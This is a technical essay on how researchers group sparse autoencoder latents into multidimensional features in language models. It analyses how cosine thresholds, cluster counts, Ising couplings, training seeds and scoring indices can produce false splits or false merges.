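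Under shattering, only chaining can keep the latents in one group, as it does for the ring of weekdays, and chaining across a surface takes many latents. At τ = 0.5, seven evenly spaced latents are enough to link a circle, but twelve latents spread as evenly as possible over a sphere would not link at all, because neighboring latents are still 63 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.45. The benchmark has 512 latents for 48 shapes, or about eleven per shape.

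Under dilution, cosine clustering would tend to break one variable into several small clusters, each covering one region.

All of these errors are false splits. False merges are more likely at low $k$, where Bhalla and colleagues found latents that were each used for several shapes. At $k=3$, the SAE can activate fewer latents than there are shapes in each data point, so it can't use a separate latent for each shape. A latent that mixes two shapes could join them, as a mixture of the two circles would, but chance alone would almost never create a link at τ = 0.5, even in 128 dimensions. It is unknown how many false merges cosine clustering would make here, because the only grouping that Bhalla and colleagues show for these shapes uses activations.

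A better SAE would not necessarily help. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares decoder similarity with a measure of activation similarity,

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

which is 0 for two latents that are never active together. One of its results is that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently of each other even if the SAE reconstructs its input exactly.

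The arrangement of decoder vectors also seems to depend heavily on which SAE is used. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on the same Llama layer, the decoder vectors matched only weakly, but the activations on points from a single variable matched strongly. Clustering the decoder vectors of two such SAEs by cosine similarity could therefore produce different groups for the same variable.

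### Grouping latents by their activations

Bhalla and colleagues propose to find groups from activations instead. They record each latent as $s_i=+1$ if it is active and $s_i=-1$ if it isn't, and then fit an Ising model, which physicists originally devised for magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other when every other latent is held fixed. Switching latent $j$ from inactive to active multiplies the odds that latent $i$ is active by $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A coupling of 0.5 raises the odds about sevenfold, a coupling of −0.5 cuts them to about a seventh, and a coupling of zero leaves them unchanged.

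In capture, the couplings within a group should be mostly positive, because the same latents are active at every point. In shattering, they should be mostly negative, because a latent for one patch excludes the latents for other patches. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues ignore the sign when forming groups, so latents that exclude each other are linked as strongly as latents that activate together. They divide the latents with a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks, then check whether a few principal components account for most of the variation in each group's activations.

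Holding the other latents fixed can prevent some false merges. Suppose a legal latent and a cooking latent are active mostly near the start of documents, so they coincide more often than chance would predict. If the SAE also has a latent for "near the start", that latent can account for the coincidence, and the coupling between the other two can be zero. If no latent represents position, the coupling stays positive and the two may be grouped together. Bhalla and colleagues write that the model removes indirect correlations "by construction", but this holds only when some latent represents the common cause. Variables that really do occur together, such as weekdays and months in dates, can also stay directly coupled.

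Mutual exclusion is even harder to interpret. A latent for the word "Monday" is never active on the same token as a latent for "Tuesday", but the same is true of a latent for "giraffe". Context helps distinguish the two cases, because when other active latents make a weekday likely, "Monday" rules out a "Tuesday" that was a real possibility, whereas "giraffe" was improbable anyway. But detecting exclusion takes a great deal of text. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 would coincide by chance about 0.1 times in ten million tokens, so finding no coincidences in a sample of that size is almost no evidence of exclusion.

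For $k$ between about 8 and 16, the couplings on the artificial shapes formed clear blocks that matched the true groups. This range fits the roughly ten dimensions that four shapes occupy together. At lower $k$, the blocks were weak because shapes shared latents, and at higher $k$, the blocks fragmented.

The data favoured this method in one respect. Activation-based methods can be misled when two shapes occur together unusually often, but Bhalla and colleagues prevented this by drawing the four shapes for each point uniformly at random.

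*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also objects that the theorem behind the Ising approach doesn't apply to TopK SAEs. According to the theorem, two latents with zero coupling are independent given all the others, but this assumes that every combination of active and inactive latents is possible. A TopK SAE always has exactly $k$ active latents, so the other latents fully determine the state of any given one: it is active if $k-1$ of them are active and inactive if $k$ are. The couplings may still be useful for finding groups in such an SAE, but they don't establish that latents are independent.

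### Nine latents from Llama

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five similarity measures on Llama-3.1-8B, using colours, days of the week and temperature. For each variable, they used labelled data to select the top three latents. A measure succeeds if its values are high for latents of the same variable and low for latents of different variables.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
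| Decoder cosine similarity | Directions of the decoder vectors | Did not recover the groups |
| Pearson correlation | Whether activations rise and fall together | Did not recover the groups |
| Pointwise mutual information | Co-activation relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | Probability that one latent is active when the other is | Among the two clearest |
| Ising coupling | Dependence with the other latents held fixed | Among the two clearest |

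They interpret the result as showing that whether latents belong to the same variable depends on which are active together, not on where their decoder vectors point. Pearson correlation also uses activations, so its failure doesn't fit this interpretation neatly. It may fail because latents differ in how often they are active. If one latent is active on 1% of tokens, and another is active on 0.01% and only when the first is, the probability that the first is active given the second is 1, but the correlation between their on–off patterns is only about 0.1.

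High cosine similarity between a colour latent and a temperature latent would lead to a false merge, while low similarity between two colour latents would lead only to a false split. Bhalla and colleagues don't say in their text which of these made cosine similarity fail. If they are right to object that latents for one variable need not be similar, we would expect low values within variables.

The choice of latents also makes false splits more likely. If Bhalla and colleagues selected the three latents with the same greedy procedure they used on the artificial shapes, the second latent for each variable is the one that best explains what the first leaves unexplained. This procedure tends to avoid latents with similar decoder vectors, so cosine similarity is less likely to group the selected latents together. The comparison is therefore fair evidence that cosine similarity can miss a group,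 but very weak evidence that it creates false merges.

The comparison is also small. Nine latents can form three groups of three in 280 ways, so the two successful measures are unlikely to have found the correct grouping by chance. But the test includes only 27 pairs of latents from different variables, whereas a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the size of the smaller SAEs in this study, has about 537 million pairs. A measure that wrongly linked one pair in a million would almost certainly make no errors on the 27 pairs but would create hundreds of false links in the dictionary.

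The selection also leaves out the latents most likely to cause errors. Conditional co-activation, for example, is vulnerable to latents that are active on a large share of tokens. A position latent active on 40% of tokens, like the one Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2, would have a conditional probability of around 0.4 given most other latents, whatever they represent.

Bhalla and colleagues ran the Ising method on one full SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a group they had not known about, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is better evidence that the method works at scale, but they don't report how many of the other groups were wrong. The weekday and month clusters that Engels and colleagues found by cosine similarity are also selected successes. Those clusters do show that cosine similarity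 can recover days of the week in some SAEs, even though it failed in Llama.

Bhalla and colleagues call their own method, grouping latents after training, a workaround. They consider it unreliable because latents that respond to more than one thing make the co-activation signal less clear. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary published by Goodfire, the company behind the study, the researchers add that they don't consider the approach the most efficient one and are developing new architectures for the purpose.

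### Benchmarks with misleading signals

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) comes closest to a test with built-in distractors. Its artificial data contain 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, and each data point combines four of them. The features are drawn independently in one dataset and are correlated in the other. The score is the average share of a feature's variance ($R^2$) that its best-matching latent or group recovers.

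| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Grouping helps a lot when the features are independent. When they are correlated, ValuePCA loses most of its advantage over single latents, while partial correlation loses only about a fifth of its advantage. This supports Bhalla and colleagues' argument for measuring how two latents are related with the others held fixed, which both partial correlation and the Ising model do. But a group can score badly because it contains unrelated latents or because it lacks some that belong, so these figures don't measure false merges separately. They also don't show how cosine clustering would have performed.

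That study mainly tests block-sparse featurizers, which learn multidimensional subspaces directly and so don't need to group latents afterwards. Goodfire reports that these featurizers recover the artificial shapes much more faithfully than an SAE does.

Another benchmark, SynthSAEBench, has 16,384 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in a hierarchy. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), each feature is a single random direction, and the scores measure how well an SAE recovers those directions. Since no feature needs more than one dimension, any cluster that joined latents for two different features would be a false merge. Researchers could therefore use the benchmark to count false merges caused by correlation and hierarchy, although it was designed to evaluate SAEs, not clusters.

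No published benchmark seems to include a planted position or frequency signal. One could be made by adding a common direction to some of Bhalla and colleagues' 48 shapes. The result would depend mainly on whether the SAE learns a separate latent for this direction or includes it in the latents for the shapes. Suppose a shape's own contribution has length 1 and the common signal, which is always present with it, has length 0.5. Separate latents would need a total activation of 1.5, while a single combined latent would need 1.12, so the sparsity penalty would favour combining them. If they were combined, the common direction would make up a fifth of each decoder vector's squared length, which would raise the cosine similarity between latents for unrelated shapes to about 0.2. Because the true groups are known, researchers could count the resulting false merges at each value of τ.

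## How thresholds and cluster counts change the groups found in language models

Researchers can look for the threshold or cluster count that recovers the groups they built into artificial data. They don't know the groups in a language model, so they have to choose a value without that check, and different choices produce different errors.

### One similarity matrix at three thresholds

Suppose an SAE has three latents for weekdays and two for months, with these cosine similarities between their decoder vectors:

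| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Tuesday | 0.70 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wednesday | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| January | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.65 |
| February | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1 |

At τ = 0.6, only the Monday–Tuesday and January–February links remain. Wednesday is left alone, which is a false split. At τ = 0.5, the Tuesday–Wednesday link also remains, and the connected components are the correct groups. At τ = 0.35, one more link, Wednesday–January, joins all five latents in a false merge.

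Any τ above 0.40 and up to 0.55 gives the correct groups. The lower limit is the strongest link between latents of different groups, and the upper limit is the weakest link that a correct group needs to stay connected. If Wednesday and January had a similarity of 0.58, no threshold would work. A single τ works for a whole dictionary only if the weakest necessary link in any group is stronger than the strongest link between any two groups, which seems very unlikely with thousands of groups.

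Choosing a cluster count can lead to the same errors. On this matrix, single linkage produces the false split with three clusters, the correct groups with two, and the false merge with one.

### The GPT-2 and Mistral runs

Engels and colleagues fixed a cluster count for one model and a threshold for the other. For GPT-2 small, they used spectral clustering to divide the roughly 25,000 decoder vectors of a layer-7 SAE into 1,000 clusters, averaging about 25 latents each. They then plotted the reconstructed activations of roughly 500 clusters along each cluster's first four principal components. The three clusters they highlight as most interesting show circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century.

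The Mistral 7B dictionary, from layer 8, has 65,536 latents, and the researchers found it difficult to run spectral clustering on all of them at once. They therefore used their nearest-neighbour rule, with $k=2$ and $\tau=0.5$, which produced roughly 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents. They inspected about 2,000 of these clusters and found the weekdays and months again, but no other cluster that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

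The Mistral weekday circle has a "weekend" representation between Saturday and Sunday, and the month circle includes seasons, with "winter" between December and January. These positions suggest that the underlying variables are time of the week and time of the year, which the extra latents fit well. The extra latents could still be called false merges under a stricter definition that allows only days in one cluster and only months in the other.

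Three highlighted clusters out of 500 and two out of 2,000 are low yields, but they don't measure the rate of false merges, because a cluster without a visible circle could still be correct. It could represent a variable in more than two dimensions, or consist of near-duplicates of a single latent. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable features. They may have failed to interpret some clusters, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few such features to find.

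The two yields are also weak evidence about which method is better, because the runs differ in model, layer, dictionary width and clustering rule. In both runs, people judged the plots by eye, which favours shapes they already expected to see.

### What the threshold sweep measured

Engels and colleagues also tested how much the Mistral result depends on τ and $k$. They reran the clustering with other values and compared every resulting cluster with their original weekday cluster using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared members by the number of latents that are in either cluster:

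$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For each setting, they recorded the highest value that any cluster reached. At low τ, all latents, including the weekday ones, form one cluster. In a middle range, which they call "reasonably stable", the weekday cluster is identifiable. At high τ, every latent is its own cluster. Changing $k$ made little difference.

This is useful evidence that the weekday cluster doesn't depend on the exact choice of τ = 0.5. But each setting is compared with the cluster found at τ = 0.5 and $k=2$, so the overlap at those settings is 1 by construction. If that cluster contained a wrong latent, a setting that returned the same cluster would still score 1, and a setting that removed the wrong latent would score lower.

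The Jaccard similarity also doesn't distinguish missing members from false merges. In the five-latent example, the best overlap with the true weekday group is 0.67 at τ = 0.6, where the cluster is missing Wednesday, and 0.60 at τ = 0.35, where it includes two months.

The most important limitation is that the sweep follows only the weekday group. Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.45 could merge a hundred pairs of unrelated clusters elsewhere in the dictionary while the weekday overlap stayed at 1. Raising $k$ could also cause false merges between other groups, because it adds weaker links and removes none. The strongest links of a weekday latent probably lead to other weekday latents, so the added links would change little for the weekday group.

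A better sweep would follow many groups at once and record, across the whole dictionary, the number of clusters, the size of the largest one, and the number of latents left unclustered. A sudden jump in the size of the largest cluster as τ falls would show where chaining starts to dominate. These numbers can be computed without labels, so they are easy to report for every τ, but they would only reveal mass merging. Two small unrelated clusters could merge without noticeably changing any of them.

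Engels and colleagues suggest replacing the cosine similarity of two latents with their Jaccard similarity whenever the Jaccard similarity is larger, and expect a large improvement. At a fixed τ this can only add links, so it could repair false splits among latents that are often active together but would leave every existing false merge in place. Taking the smaller of the two similarities would remove links, but it would also break up a circle whose latents are rarely active on the same token.

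### How many latents HDBSCAN leaves out

HDBSCAN leaves most latents in real dictionaries unassigned. With cosine distance, it labels more than 90% of the latents as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 small, the share it places in clusters is highest in layer 4, at only about 35%. In GPT-2 small's last layer, it can also label more than 90% of the latents as noise, depending on the settings.

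A latent that HDBSCAN leaves out can't be part of a false merge, but the remaining clusters may still be wrong. Some of the 90% of Gemma latents it leaves out may also have relatives. With a minimum cluster size of 3, for example, two latents that belong together but have no third relative both count as noise.

If HDBSCAN is right that at least 65% of the GPT-2 latents, or about 16,000, have no close group, then a spectral run with 1,000 clusters would put at least 15,000 of them, or 60% of the dictionary, in clusters with latents to which they aren't closely related. This is a rough estimate, because HDBSCAN may be too strict and its best layer was not the one that Engels and colleagues used. But it suggests that most members of a typical spectral cluster could be there only because spectral clustering has to put every latent somewhere.

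### Cluster size and the number of dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the members of a cluster occupy fewer dimensions than there are members. They used spectral clustering on a published GPT-2 SAE. For the Mistral SAE of Engels and colleagues, they connected all pairs of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, without limiting each latent to its nearest neighbours. For every cluster with more than three members, they divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to cover 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral.

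They interpret these ratios as a sign that several latents share a low-dimensional structure. If so, the ratio might help tell a real variable from a shared component. Seven evenly spaced weekday vectors on a flat circle need two components, so their ratio is 3.5. Vectors that share only one component should need far more dimensions.

Unrelated vectors give a ratio of roughly 1.25 rather than 1. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average vector first. For $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length, this leaves equal variance along $n-1$ directions, so covering 80% of the variance takes about $0.8n$ components. Adding a shared component to all the vectors doesn't change the ratio, because subtracting the average removes it. Both medians are above 1.25, so the typical cluster seems to have more structure than one uniform shared component can explain.

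But this conclusion depends on the average having been removed, and Dalili and Mahdavi don't describe that step. Without it, a shared component that makes up a fraction $s$ of every vector's squared length becomes the leading principal component. A large cluster with otherwise unrelated members then has a ratio of about

$$\frac{1-s}{0.8-s}\qquad (s<0.8)$$

The ratio is 1.67 at $s$ = 0.5, the same as the Mistral median, and 2.18 at $s$ = 0.63, the same as the GPT-2 median. These matches are a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, but they mean shared components alone could produce ratios of this size.

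Even with the average removed, a high ratio doesn't rule out a false merge. If chaining joins the flat weekday circle to another flat circle of seven latents in a perpendicular plane, the merged cluster has 14 latents in four dimensions. Covering 80% of the variance takes all four components, so the ratio is 14/4 = 3.5, the same as for each circle alone. The ratio can also rise when the members have different amounts of a shared component, because subtracting the average doesn't remove those differences.

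A ratio near that of random groups is therefore a reason to suspect that a cluster isn't one variable, but a high ratio doesn't settle whether it is. Applying this test to real clusters requires the ratio for random groups of the same size, which Dalili and Mahdavi don't give. We also can't conclude from their two medians that GPT-2 and Mistral differ, because the clustering rules were different.

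### Changing the dictionary's width or the layer

A threshold that works for one dictionary may fail for a wider one. At τ = 0.5, a flat circle covered by five evenly spaced latents splits into single latents, while the same circle covered by ten forms one cluster, although the model's representation hasn't changed.

A wider dictionary also gives each latent more chances to form a false link. Suppose one in 50,000 pairs of unrelated latents has a similarity above τ. A dictionary of 25,000 latents then has about 0.5 false links per latent, and one of 65,536 has about 1.3. If links are random, chains of them start to join many latents into one cluster at about one link per latent, so the same τ could give many small clusters in the first dictionary and one very large cluster in the second. Real false links aren't randomly distributed, so the change may not happen at exactly that point.

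A fixed cluster count transfers between dictionaries no better than a fixed threshold. With 1,000 clusters, each cluster has on average about 16 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 and about 66 in the Mistral dictionary. Scaling the count in proportion to the width would be right only if a wider SAE represents proportionally more variables. If it uses the extra latents to cover the same variables more finely, the correct count stays the same and the groups grow. Wider SAEs probably do some of both. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* used two counts, 512 and 768, for Gemma 2 9B.

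The amount of similarity that comes from shared components can differ between layers. If all latents in a layer share a component equally, τ = 0.5 acts like a threshold of 0.44 on the rest of their vectors when the shared fraction $s$ is 0.1, and like a threshold of 0.29 when $s$ is 0.3. The layer with $s$ = 0.3 would therefore have more links, even if the rest of the vectors were arranged the same way in both layers.

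### Changing the training seed

The random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights also has a large effect on which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity of the pairs, once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

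Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the sixth feedforward network of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward network of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents still had a clear interpretation, so they aren't simply failures of training.

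The proportion of shared latents falls as the dictionary gets wider or as more latents are active on each token, and it rises with longer training. In GPT-2, SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of latents shared. In Pythia, the proportion was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the final layer.

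If each member of a seven-latent cluster had an independent 42% chance of recurring, all seven would recur in only 0.2% of new runs. The chances are surely not independent, because an SAE that has learned Monday is likely to learn Tuesday too. But a researcher who tunes τ until one SAE gives attractive groups still has no guarantee that the same τ will work for another seed, since many of the vectors will be different.

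Latents in clusters may be more reproducible than average. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested six simple measurements as predictors of whether a latent recurs in other runs. The best predictor was the latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In random pairs of one recurring and one non-recurring latent, the recurring one has the higher value about 82% of the time. This surprised the researchers, who had expected isolated directions to recur more because every run would have to find them.

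Reproducibility also depended strongly on sparsity in their SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and counted a latent as stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and only 3% when 256 were active. With 256, most latents were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

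This result is about single latents and doesn't show that neighbours belong together. The activations of a stable latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary had a median correlation of at most 0.03, compared with 0.90 for matched latents in different runs. Correlations between neighbours would be low if the latents responded to different values of the same variable, but also if they were unrelated and merely shared a component.

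Similar clusters in several dictionaries are more convincing if the SAEs started from different seeds. The developers of Gemma Scope told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs used the same seed. Maps of HDBSCAN clusters look alike in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B, such as layers 11 to 14, but this may be partly because the SAEs started from the same weights.

### Methods for choosing a cluster count

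There are several methods for choosing the number of clusters from the data. One is the eigengap heuristic, which uses the eigenvalues of the Laplacian matrix from spectral clustering. *A Unified Model Selection Technique for Spectral Clustering Based Motion Segmentation* (2024) describes sorting the eigenvalues from smallest to largest, finding the largest gap between consecutive ones, and taking the number of eigenvalues before that gap as the cluster count. If a graph has $c$ separate components, its Laplacian has exactly $c$ eigenvalues of zero, and a clear gap after them gives the correct count.

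The gap is small when a component is a long ring. For $n$ latents in a ring with equal links, the first nonzero eigenvalue is $1-\cos(360°/n)$, which is 0.38 for seven latents but only 0.02 for thirty. A circle tiled by many latents therefore looks almost disconnected, and one such circle is enough to make the gap small for the whole dictionary. The heuristic also depends on which links are in the graph. If the researcher has already removed links below τ, the number of zero eigenvalues is just the number of components that τ has produced, including falsely merged ones.

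The silhouette score compares each latent's average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b$:

$$\text{silhouette}=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and a latent alone in its cluster usually gets 0. *Kernel learning approaches for summarising and combining posterior similarity matrices* (2020) describes the usual procedure of trying several cluster counts and keeping the one with the highest average score. This works on the five-latent matrix when the distance is one minus the cosine similarity. The correct two clusters average 0.47, while the three clusters with Wednesday on its own average 0.38.

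The silhouette score fails on vectors arranged in a flat circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, their average cosine distance from each other is 1.17, because days on opposite sides point in nearly opposite directions. Unrelated latents are at a distance of about 1, so each day is closer on average to them than to the other days, and the correct cluster scores −0.14. Splitting the week into three pairs and a single day raises the score to 0.30.

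A shared intensity direction can reverse this result. If half of every weekday vector's squared length lies along that direction, the distances within the week are halved, and the whole week scores 0.42, while the pairs still score 0.30. The silhouette score is therefore higher for the whole week only because the vectors share a component, and an irrelevant shared component would raise it in the same way.

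In a large dictionary, any one variable also has little effect on the average score. Changing the seven weekday scores from −0.14 to 0.30 would raise the average over the Mistral dictionary by less than 0.0001. The thousands of latents without close relatives would determine which cluster count has the highest average.

A third approach is to repeat the clustering on random subsets and choose a setting at which the same groups keep appearing. This can reveal groups that depend on a single link, such as weekdays and months merged through Wednesday and January. But it can also split correct rings. If each of seven evenly spaced weekday latents has an 80% chance of being in the subset, the remaining ones form one cluster at τ = 0.5 in only about 70% of subsets. In the others, gaps in different parts of the ring split it.

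Training new SAEs from different seeds is a stronger version of this test, but it takes a lot of compute. It shows whether the group depends on one particular dictionary, without deleting latents from the ring. Individual latents often have no match in another SAE, so the natural comparison is between the texts on which whole clusters are active. Neither test can reveal a false merge with a stable cause. For example, if the model has a strong position direction, many SAEs may learn topic latents that include it, and the same unrelated topics could cluster together every time.

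No published work seems to have used any of these methods to choose a cluster count for SAE decoder vectors. The nearest case is *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), which applies k-means to embedding spaces, tries six counts from 3 to 100, and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score. A dictionary of tens of thousands of latents would need far more than 100 clusters.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

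There is also a mathematical limit to what any clustering rule can do. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no rule that turns a table of distances into groups can have all three of the following properties:

- *Scale invariance:* multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- *Richness:* every possible division into groups is the result for some table of distances.
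- *Consistency:* shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them doesn't change the groups.

Single linkage can satisfy any two of richness, scale invariance and consistency, depending on its stopping rule. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it lacks richness because it can't return any other number. If it stops at a fixed distance, it lacks scale invariance. If it stops at a fraction of the largest pairwise distance, it lacks consistency because moving two groups further apart can raise the threshold and merge groups elsewhere.

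Scale invariance has a concrete meaning for decoder vectors. For a component that all latents share equally, the formula with shared fraction $s$ and remainder similarity $r$ rearranges to

$$1-\cos(d_i,d_j)=(1-s)(1-r)$$

The shared component multiplies every distance by $1-s$. A scale-invariant rule would produce the same groups with or without this component, whereas a fixed threshold τ can produce different ones. Fixing the number of clusters also avoids this problem, but only if the researcher already knows how many groups there are. Neither a scale-invariant rule nor a fixed cluster count helps when only some latents share the component.

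The theorem applies to rules that have to handle every possible table of distances. A method could still work well on the dictionaries SAEs learn, if those have some regularity that the method can use. The theorem also does not give the error rate of any particular rule. But it does mean that a researcher who wants a rule with no arbitrary setting has to give up at least one of the three properties, and should state which.

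## Tests that can expose a false merge

No clustering rule guarantees correct groups, so researchers have to test clusters after forming them. They have scored the shape of a cluster's reconstructed activations, compared clusters with co-activation patterns, run random groups through the same analysis, and intervened on the model. Each test can miss some false merges.

### Scoring whether a cluster can be divided

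Engels and colleagues turned each condition in their definition of irreducibility into a score. They reconstruct a cluster's activations, drop the tokens on which no member is active, and project the rest onto pairs of consecutive principal components (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5). They then score each two-dimensional projection.

The *separability index* is the mutual information between the two coordinates $a$ and $b$, at the rotation $R$ where it is lowest:

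$$S(f)=\min_{R}\,\big[H(a)+H(b)-H(a,b)\big]$$

Here $H(a)$ and $H(b)$ are the entropies of the two coordinates, which measure how uncertain each value is, and $H(a,b)$ is the entropy of the pair.

Mutual information is zero if knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. Engels and colleagues estimate it by counting the points in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid, and they repeat this for 1,000 angles. Despite its name, a high separability index means the feature is hard to separate.

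The *ε-mixture index* is the largest share of points that a narrow band can contain:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\;P\!\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

The direction $v$ and the offset $c$ set the position of the band, and $\epsilon=0.1$ sets its relative width. A high value means that many points lie near one line, which happens when part of the feature is often absent.

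An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, but there is no natural cutoff for either. A Gaussian cloud, which is perfectly separable, has a mixture index of about 0.08. Points spread evenly around a perfect circle have a mixture index of about 0.22, because a band along the edge contains a long arc. The circle therefore scores worse than the cloud on the mixture index and better only on the separability index. On artificial data, Engels and colleagues interpreted a mixture index of 0.18 as meaning that a feature was unlikely to be a mixture and 0.26 as meaning that it was likely to be one, and the circle's value falls between these.

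They averaged both indices over the planes and ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $(1-M_\epsilon)\,S$. The weekday cluster came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They also sorted the clusters by each index separately and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two positions. This put the weekdays 8th, the months 105th and the years 12th, so the rank of the months depends heavily on how the two indices are combined.

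These ranks show that the scores respond to circles. They are weaker evidence that the clusters are correct, because the researchers had picked all three clusters by looking for structure in plots of the same reconstructions. The ranks also don't measure how often a false merge gets a high score.

### The clusters that outranked the weekdays

Eight clusters ranked above the weekday cluster. When Engels and colleagues coloured the plots of the top clusters by the current token, they saw clear patterns in all of them. In two, which they call the "such" and "B" clusters, the points also seemed to group by the *next* token in a way that the current token didn't explain. They suggest this might support the idea that models represent belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of the process that generates the text.

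The word "such" can be followed by "as" or "a", among other words. If the points in its cluster ran along a continuum from expecting "as" to expecting "a", the cluster could represent a real variable. But the model might instead have a separate direction for each continuation. The cluster would then resemble the one for senses of "side", whose latents share a word but otherwise represent mutually exclusive options. A component that is the same at every point doesn't affect either index, so the scores can't show whether the shared word made the decoder vectors similar.

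The mixture index is meant to detect mutually exclusive options, but it can miss them because it is computed in only two dimensions at a time. Suppose a cluster has seven latents for dog breeds, with perpendicular decoder vectors, equal activations and equal frequency. In the full space, the poodle coordinate is zero for six of the seven breeds, so the mixture index would be 0.86. But the principal components all have the same variance, so their orientation is arbitrary. In one possible plane, the seven breeds form a regular heptagon. No narrow band in that plane contains more than two of them, so the index falls to 0.29, the same value as for seven weekdays on a flat circle.

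This problem is less severe if one breed is much more common than the rest, because the first component then mostly separates that breed from the others. A more reliable solution is to search for the band in all the cluster's dimensions at once.

### Dependence without a common variable

The separability index can also be high for unrelated latents. This can happen when a shared signal, such as position in the document, makes two otherwise independent coordinates larger or smaller together.

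For example, suppose each coordinate is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the signal triples both half the time. The separability index is then at most 0.18 bits. If the signal multiplies them by ten instead, the index can reach 0.56 bits. Engels and colleagues treat values below 0.5 bits as a sign of separability, so a shared signal would have to be very strong to make the index misleadingly high in this way.

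The filtering step is a more serious problem. Suppose two latents are each active on 1% of tokens, independently of one another. Filtering keeps only the tokens on which at least one is active. Nearly all of these have exactly one active, so the state of one latent nearly determines the state of the other. Filtering therefore raises the mutual information between their on–off states from zero to 0.96 bits. With two latents, the mixture index still reveals the problem, because about half the points lie along each axis. It becomes less effective as the cluster grows, because each latent accounts for a smaller share of the points.

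Random groups put through the same filter would have the same artificial dependence. Comparing a cluster's score with those of random groups of equal size and similar activation frequency is therefore more informative than ranking it against other clusters.

### Agreement with co-activation

Co-activation can provide evidence that doesn't come from the decoder vectors. Li and colleagues tested whether latents that are active in the same passages also have similar decoder vectors. They ran up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, divided the text into 256-token blocks, and recorded which of about 16,000 layer-12 latents were active in each block.

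Their most successful measure of co-activation was the phi coefficient. Let $m_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both latents are active, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither is, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one is. If latent $i$ is active in $n_i$ of $N$ blocks, then

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 if two latents are always active in the same blocks and 0 if they are independent. Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to these values and, separately, to decoder cosine similarities. They compared the two sets of clusters using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level after they shuffled the cosine cluster labels. In a second test, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's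 co-activation cluster from its decoder vector. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random vectors.

Decoder similarity and co-activation are clearly related across this dictionary, but the number of standard deviations doesn't show how strongly. With 16,000 latents, even slight agreement falls far outside the range produced by shuffled labels. With two clusters of equal size, a result of 954 standard deviations would need only about 64% of latents to fall on matching sides, compared with 50% by chance.

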